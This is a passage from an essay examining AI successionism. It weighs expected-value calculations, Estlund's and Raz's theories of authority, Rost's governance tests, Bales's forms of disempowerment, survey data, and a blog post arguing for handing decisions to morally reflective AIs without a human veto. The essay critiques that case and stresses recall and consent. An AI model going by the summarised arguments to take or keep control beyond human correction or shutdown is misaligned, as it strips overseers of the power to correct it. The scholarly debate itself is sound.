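| The same optimist, expecting a small gain | 80% | 70% | 1.5 | 0.84 | No |

The person in the middle should hand over control only if the machines' future would be more than about 17 times as good as ours. For the optimist, the threshold is about 1.8 times. So two people who agree about consciousness and aims can still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how good a future could get.

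Whoever chooses the gain can therefore largely determine the answer. Someone who put both chances at 1% would still have to hand over control if the gain were a million, since the expected value would be 100. The same reasoning could justify giving your savings to a stranger who promises to return them a trillionfold. Philosophers disagree about whether to follow expected values that far, but a calculation deserves little trust when its largest number is also the one with the least evidence.

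The sum also gives the worst machine future a value of zero, but conscious machines with bad aims could do much worse. For example, they could create billions of other minds to work for them and not care whether those minds suffered. Humans already treat chickens much like this. With the middle person's chances and a gain of 20, the first sum gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2, which narrowly favours the machines. If a quarter of the futures with conscious machines and bad aims are as terrible as the good ones are wonderful, they subtract 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 20, which is also 1.2, so the expected value of a machine future falls to zero.

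This makes machine consciousness less reassuring than successionists suggest. If the machines feel nothing, the future may contain nothing of value, but nobody in it suffers. Making machines more likely to be conscious helps only if their aims are good enough.

Counting the human future as 1 is also generous. An impartial judge might decide that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs all human happiness, and give our future a negative number. A future run by machines that felt nothing would then be better than ours, but so would an empty planet. This judge would therefore have more in common with Torres's pro-extinctionists than with Faggella, who wants consciousness to spread.

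People could also get much of the gain without giving up control. Happy machines could live in a world that humans still governed, and Shulman and Bostrom's compromises would leave room for both. Comparing a planet of blissful machines with a planet of ordinary humans leaves out this option. It also leaves out the eight billion people alive now and the question of who would have the right to make such a choice for them.

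Finally, the sum leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose people could wait until they knew whether the machines were conscious and had good aims, and hand over control only if both were true. With a gain of 20, the 6% chance of a good successor is worth 1.2. In the other 94% of cases people would keep a human future worth 1, which brings the total to 2.14. Handing over at once is worth 1.2 at best. Waiting would therefore be better unless the delay itself lost a great deal of value, but it works only if people can find out what the machines are like and can still make the decision when they do.

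## Do better values give anyone the right to be in control?

If careful study showed that machine values really were better than human ones, many successionists would conclude that the machines should take over. Thomas Jefferson rejected a similar conclusion about intelligence in a February 1809 letter to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who campaigned against slavery. Grégoire had sent him a book on literature by Black writers because Jefferson had once expressed doubts in print about Black people's intelligence. Jefferson replied that he would like to see those doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He wrote that Isaac Newton's greater understanding didn't make him lord of anyone else's person or property.

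Jefferson did not live by this principle. He enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, and in a letter to the poet Joel Barlow that October he called his reply to Grégoire "a very soft answer" and belittled the evidence in the book. The principle can still be right, and his own case shows why people need it, because he was judging the intelligence of Black people while profiting from their enslavement.

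Newton's example is about talent, and a successionist might say that values are different. But even if Newton had been a saint as well as a genius, he would have had no right to give away a farmer's savings, even to a better cause than any she would have chosen. Politics is harder because a country needs some decisions that bind everyone, and somebody has to make them. A successionist could argue that it should be whoever has the best values.

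### Estlund's question

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to be in charge. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and he answers people who make it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which ones those are, and that it would be stupid to vote on how to treat a dying patient. But a doctor who knows exactly which operation you need can't perform it just because she knows. Her right to operate comes mainly from your consent.

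Someone could reply that being correct is what gives a person the right to rule. Estlund rejected this in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006). If it were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to govern everyone else by settling whether Catholicism was true. And if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide that it was true. Estlund thinks Catholics wouldn't have this right even if Catholicism were true.

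Estlund proposes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many that are mistaken. Crazy or vicious views don't count, so a racist can't veto equal rights. Rule by experts fails the test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Democracy passes, but he doesn't think its fairness is enough, since tossing a coin is also fair and nobody would make laws that way. He compares democracy to a jury. A guilty verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are a reasonably good way of finding the truth.

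People could reasonably doubt that a machine had better values than ours even if it did, just as they could reasonably doubt Catholicism even if it were true. A Buddhist, a socialist and a farmer in Kansas could each hear the machine's arguments and still reasonably doubt that its values were the best. On Estlund's view, the machine wouldn't be entitled to govern them even if they were all wrong.

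Estlund does think there can be legitimate bosses, as he explained in *On Bosses* (2006). Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that knowing best is a much better reason to be boss than being more numerous, and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan has a point about numbers. But a majority in a working democracy gets less control than the machine would, because the losers can try to remove it at the next election.

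Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the well informed, also replies that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, an argument Caplan praises in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. This is different from saying that experts should have power. Brennan's argument might justify restricting humans if they governed badly enough. But suspending a drunk surgeon doesn't give the job to the best surgeon in the hospital. Someone still has to appoint a replacement, and the patient still has to agree.

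Successionists could find more support in Estlund's own theory. He thinks you can be under an authority you never accepted if refusing it would have been wrong. Suppose a friend has often helped you and now badly needs help cleaning his garage. You may have a duty to work under his direction even if you say no. Estlund calls this normative consent, and he uses it to explain why people must accept the verdicts of courts they never agreed to. A successionist could say it would also be wrong to refuse machines that would end war and poverty. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* raises a related objection, that Estlund's reasoning supports whichever procedure best solves the moral problem, and so might not support democracy.

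This is a good objection, but it isn't enough to give machines a right to be in control. Estlund points out that your friend isn't allowed to force you to clean the garage, so a duty to accept someone's authority doesn't by itself permit coercion. What people have reason to believe also matters. You do nothing wrong by turning away a stranger who promises to end poverty if everyone obeys him, even if he really could do it and no one knows that.

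A wiser ruler might also have worse options. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that what is feasible can depend on who decides. For example, people might put up with food rationing from a parliament they had elected but riot if a machine imposed it. The machine's best choice could then be worse than a mediocre choice by the parliament.

### Trusting a record

Perhaps people wouldn't have to accept that the machine has better values if they could see that its decisions worked. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A diabetic doesn't need to understand how her insulin pump calculates a dose, as long as it keeps her blood sugar steady.

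But she needs a separate meter to know that it does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that Raz's theory and most others about government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so citizens can follow the reasons their rulers give and notice when power is abused. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent government against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to shut it down, and finds serious failures on four. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these. The other two are that people couldn't understand the government's reasons and would permanently lack the power to challenge it.

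Rost may be too pessimistic about how much people can judge. A beginner who can't find a grandmaster's moves can still see who won the game, and anyone can see whether there has been a famine. But a machine's answers to moral questions on which philosophers disagree are much harder to check, and the machine's better values would matter most on those questions.

### The case for handing over anyway

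The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks those hard questions are the best reason to hand over control to AIs. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) is a personal guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI. Like Shiller, Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, since developers rather than evolution would shape their characters. AIs could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with crises that move too quickly for humans to handle.

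The post compares three futures. In the first and best, AIs work out which values are right and act on them. In the second, there are no moral truths to find, so AIs seek a compromise between the views that people would hold after careful reflection. In the third, nobody steers the future by any particular values. Bentham's Bulldog expects the third if humans stay in charge, and guesses that the second would be worth less than a tenth as much as the first, and the third less than a tenth as much as the second.

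These guesses depend on how bad a moral mistake could be. According to one theory, the best population has the most total happiness, even if each person is barely happy. According to a rival theory, adding a person is good only if their life is better than some minimum. The first theory's ideal world could be actively bad according to the second. If people spread across the galaxy and chose the wrong theory, they might lose nearly everything of value. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people probably wouldn't listen if an AI told them the right answer, much as people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong often keep eating it.

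The post sets six conditions for handing over most important decisions.

| Condition | What Bentham's Bulldog wants to see |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from studying how they work inside |
| Philosophical ability | A real interest in moral truth, and skill that could be tested by asking professional philosophers whether AIs surpass the best humans |
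| No lock-in | Willingness to go on revising their values |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current AIs lack |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | Good decisions when little is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions with AI advice |

These demanding conditions make the proposal much more careful than a plan to let the cleverest machine take control. But all six are about the machines, and none requires the agreement of the people they would govern, though Bentham's Bulldog hopes a handover would come about through deals or by giving AIs political rights. Estlund could accept that a machine met every condition and still ask what gave it the right to rule.

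Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. People already hand power to elected representatives, and nobody thinks that voters who know nothing about cancer should choose cancer treatments. But voters can remove their representatives, and patients can refuse the treatment. Both examples therefore support letting AIs decide some things for us only if we keep the power to stop them.

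The post also rejects letting humans keep a veto, arguing that letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. That is true of chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A veto over government also protects people whose interests the expert has overlooked, or who want something else.

A harder argument to answer is that if digital minds eventually outnumber humans by an enormous factor, keeping humans in charge would leave nearly everyone without a say. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be a far greater injustice than outvoting humans. The argument would be powerful if those minds already existed and could suffer, but we would be deciding whether to create them. Creating a majority wouldn't justify giving it control, just as a government that brought in a billion loyal voters right before an election couldn't defend the result by pointing out that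 they were now the majority.

### Power grabs and lock-in

Several readers who commented at Forethought worried about who would create AI voters. One pointed out that companies and states can rewrite an AI's entire character, which they can't do to a person. If AIs could vote, powerful people could create millions of them to vote the way their creators wanted. If AIs ran every institution, anyone who became able to alter the AIs would gain control of all the institutions at once.

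Bentham's Bulldog had suggested, as safeguards, that governments could build the AIs together in an international project, or hand over power only if leading models from rival companies agreed on the plan. The commenter doubted that this would help, since only a few companies would have to conspire. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by a corporation wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't qualify. The commenter replied that a company could make its AIs virtuous to encourage the handover and take control of them later. This seems right, so the machines would need protection from tampering by their builders as well as good values. But that protection would make it harder for anyone to correct a mistake in those values.

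Another reader doubted that an AI could find a fair compromise between the values of ten billion people, because the information doesn't exist. He wrote that he had voted for Brexit and that people were always telling him why and getting it wrong. Someone else posted an AI-written critique, which included the objection that nobody can test whether an AI has found the right answer in ethics without already knowing it. A survey of philosophers would show whether they were impressed, which is weaker evidence. Bentham's Bulldog promised further essays on this and stressed that the claim was conditional: people should hand over control if they have the necessary guarantees.

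To guard against lock-in, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that keep reconsidering their values, and a legal process through which humans could take back control if the handover came too early. The post adds that human control carries the same kind of risk, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years. But humans who keep control can still hand it over later. After a handover, they can get it back only if the machines let them or if people have kept enough power to insist.

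### Human control over animals

Appeals to consent may sound strange coming from humans, who control billions of animals that never agreed to it. If control requires consent, our control over animals seems illegitimate. If it doesn't, machines might not need our consent to control us.

Control can be justified without consent, as when someone takes an injured dog to the vet or a parent controls a toddler. We accept parents' control because toddlers can't run their own lives, and because parents are supposed to use their power for the child's good and can lose it if they don't. Rost describes a theory that treats governments as trustees in a similar way. They can govern people who didn't choose them, but they have to act in those people's interests, and someone must be able to take their power away.

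By this standard, people who run a good animal sanctuary may have legitimate control over the animals in it. Factory farmers don't, because they use their power against the animals. Given how many animals people farm, most direct human control over animals' lives is probably illegitimate.

This record counts against human control over animals, but it doesn't follow that someone else should control humans. If a man beats his dog, a court can take the dog away, but it doesn't take away his vote or appoint a guardian to run his life. People could likewise limit their power over animals, perhaps by appointing an advocate who could overrule the animals' owners. A machine with better values than ours might do that job well.

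Our record with other animals also counts against giving more capable beings unchecked power over those who can't resist it. Chickens suffer because cheap meat is convenient for us and they can't stop us. We have assumed that the machines would have better values than ours, but people under their control would depend on those values staying good.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks we would have reason to object to an AI's control even if better values did give it the right to be in control. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, he relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, under which you are unfree if someone can interfere in your choices without having to consider your interests, even if they never interfere. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. Morgan Luck disagrees in *Super-AI*, a paper from Charles Sturt University. He argues that rule by a friendly AI might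 be bad for other reasons, but not because it made us less free, provided the AI tried to give us as much freedom as possible and interfered only for the right reasons.

Luck may be right that people under such an AI would have more day-to-day choices than they do now. But they couldn't get rid of it unless it agreed. Many people would mind this and could say so, whereas a well-treated dog doesn't seem to mind its owner having that kind of control.

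### Standing without ruling in "Zoopolis"

Animals can have a place in politics without ruling. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that animals should have political rights that depend on their relationship with us.

They think domesticated animals should be citizens, because humans brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. A dog can't vote or read a law, but neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities, who are still citizens. In both cases, people who know them well can learn what they want and speak for them. Wild animals should count as sovereign communities with a right to their own territory, so people couldn't clear a forest merely because they had a better use for it. Undomesticated animals that live among us, such as pigeons and rats, would be something like foreign residents, safe from expulsion but without all the rights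 and duties of citizens.

The philosopher Oscar Horta objects to treating wild animals as sovereign. Most of them die soon after birth, often painfully, and he thinks their communities resemble failed states, which outsiders may have a duty to help. By the same argument, a machine that judged that humans governed themselves terribly might conclude that our sovereignty deserved no respect. Donaldson and Kymlicka allow some help for wild animals, as long as it doesn't end the animals' independence. We could reasonably ask a machine that set out to cure our diseases to respect the same limit.

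*Zoopolis* also suggests how people could treat conscious machines justly without handing over control. Machines could have legal protection and representatives who spoke for their interests. But dogs don't vote because they aren't able to, and since a clever machine would be able to, people would need another reason to refuse it an equal vote. The danger that someone would mass-produce voters is a good reason to limit the number of machine votes, but not to ignore machines' views.

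### How much power to give up

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. Machines could gain more power to do things without leaving us with less, since a machine that cured cancer would leave people able to do more. Even power over others can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and it is for their benefit.

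Bales describes three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by holding illegitimate power over them. It could incapacitate them, so that they could no longer get food or build decent lives. Or it could disenfranchise humanity by taking over the decisions that shape civilisation. One of these can happen without another. For example, humans might live well on Earth and govern themselves while AIs ran the rest of the galaxy. Nobody would be incapacitated, but humanity would have no say in most of what happened. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a very similar arrangement, with humans keeping the solar system.

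Bales doesn't say that this would be bad. He thinks it might even be just for the AIs to have most of the influence if they had moral status and there were very many of them. But he adds that this wouldn't make it desirable when people were still deciding whether to create them.

His distinctions help separate four things people may mean by letting AI decide. The standards of evidence and consent in the table are a proposal, based on how much people could lose if they were wrong.

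| Arrangement | Power that humans keep | Evidence needed | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | They make every decision, though an adviser that shapes their beliefs can still steer them. | The advice is usually good, and people can compare it with other sources. | That of whoever asks for it, who can ignore it |
| Delegated decisions that people can recall | They set the aims and can replace the machine, as a team can replace its coach. | A good record at the task, independent checks, and regular proof that recall works | That of the affected public, through laws it can change |
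| Shared rule | They can block major decisions but can't make all of them alone. | Reliable values across many situations, protection against tampering, and good evidence that the machines have interests of their own to represent | Something like approval of a new constitution, with protection for those who voted against it |
| Irreversible transfer | None that the machines couldn't take away | Near certainty that the machines' values are good and will stay good, since nobody could correct a mistake | Agreement far wider than a majority, and some answer to people not yet born, who can't be asked |

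Machines with better values would be good candidates for the first two arrangements. People might be foolish to ignore their advice, just as a patient can be foolish to ignore her doctor. Shared rule would require more than good values, because sharing power mainly protects those with interests at stake.

Delegation can turn into a transfer of control without anyone deciding it should. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A city that let an AI set its train timetables would give up only a low-level decision. But if the AI also ran the power stations, the courts and the banks, and nobody remembered how to run them without it, the city might keep its legal right to switch the AI off but be unable to use it. Rost therefore requires that people be able to override a machine without needing abilities they don't have. He also warns that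 safeguards such as audits, courts and shutdown procedures would tend to fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what the machine is doing.

### Why irreversibility raises the burden of proof

A simple calculation shows how much the power to recall a machine is worth. Suppose good machines would make each year one unit better than it would be under humans, while bad ones would make each year nine units worse, and count only the next 1,000 years. (These numbers are invented.) If people could detect bad machines and remove them within five years, a mistake would cost 45 units, while a good choice would gain 1,000. With *p* as the chance that the machines are good, handing over would be worthwhile if:

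1,000*p* > 45(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above about 4%. If nobody could ever remove the machines, a mistake would cause a loss of 9,000 units, and people would need to be more than 90% sure.

Now suppose that recall works nine times out of ten. The average mistake would last 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104.5 years and lose about 940 units, so the required confidence would rise from 4% to about 48%. Bentham's Bulldog is right that reversible handovers are much easier to justify, but people must be able to reverse them in practice, not just have the legal right to do so.

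The calculation leaves out what could be lost by waiting. If humans were about to destroy themselves, it could be reasonable to take a larger risk. The calculation also covers only outcomes. Even if people were 95% sure that the machines would rule well, an irreversible transfer would take away other people's power to object, including that of everyone born later. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery on her own body, the people who handed over control would be accepting a risk for everyone.

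### What people say they want

If successionists believe that change should be voluntary, as Sutton says he does, they need to know whether people would choose it. Researchers at IE University in Madrid have asked people about replacing politicians with AI. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, have asked Americans whether the most advanced systems should exist. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what they expect to happen, in the largest survey of that group.

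| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data | 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents in favour; 60% of Americans against |
| Sentience Institute, 2021 and 2023 | 3,500 American adults over both years | Bans on advanced AI, and legal rights for sentient AI | In 2023, 63% for banning AI smarter than humans, 69% for banning sentient AI, and 38% for giving sentient AI legal rights |
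| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% said as quickly as possible |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom answered this question | The chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median answer of 10% |

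Of the evidence here, the IE University result most favors letting AI govern. But the question was about giving an AI some seats in a parliament, which would at most let it share power, and a later parliament could reverse the decision. People who are fed up with politicians might say yes without having thought much about AI. Opinions also varied widely between countries, and 69% of British respondents opposed the idea.

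The two American surveys suggest that most Americans don't want developers to build the machines yet, let alone hand control to them. The Future of Life Institute has an interest in that answer, but the Sentience Institute found something similar two years earlier. The Future of Life Institute has also collected more than 133,000 signatures on a statement about superintelligence, according to Rost. The signatures show that many people care about the issue, but they don't show how common their view is, because people who disagree had no reason to sign.

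Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely the outcome was, not whether it should happen, so someone who welcomed permanent human disempowerment could give the same answer as someone who was terrified of it. The median of 10% means that half of those who answered thought the chance was at least that high, which is alarming if they dread the outcome, but their answers don't show whether they do. The question also combined extinction and disempowerment, although Shiller's volunteers and Bales's flourishing but disenfranchised humans would regard them as very different.

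These surveys all predate 2026, and opinions may have changed as AI has improved. In better surveys, pollsters could ask separately about advice, delegation that can be revoked, shared rule and permanent transfer of control, and ask AI researchers which of these arrangements they would accept. Even then, an answer to a pollster wouldn't be consent, just as a person who tells a researcher she would donate a kidney hasn't agreed to an operation. A majority also can't consent for everyone else, even if 51% of Europeans are in favor.

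Surveys also can't show whether people ought to agree. A majority might refuse machines that would govern very well, or welcome machines that would ruin them. But a successionist who claims to have humanity's permission needs evidence of it, and these surveys contain no evidence that people would permit a transfer they couldn't reverse.
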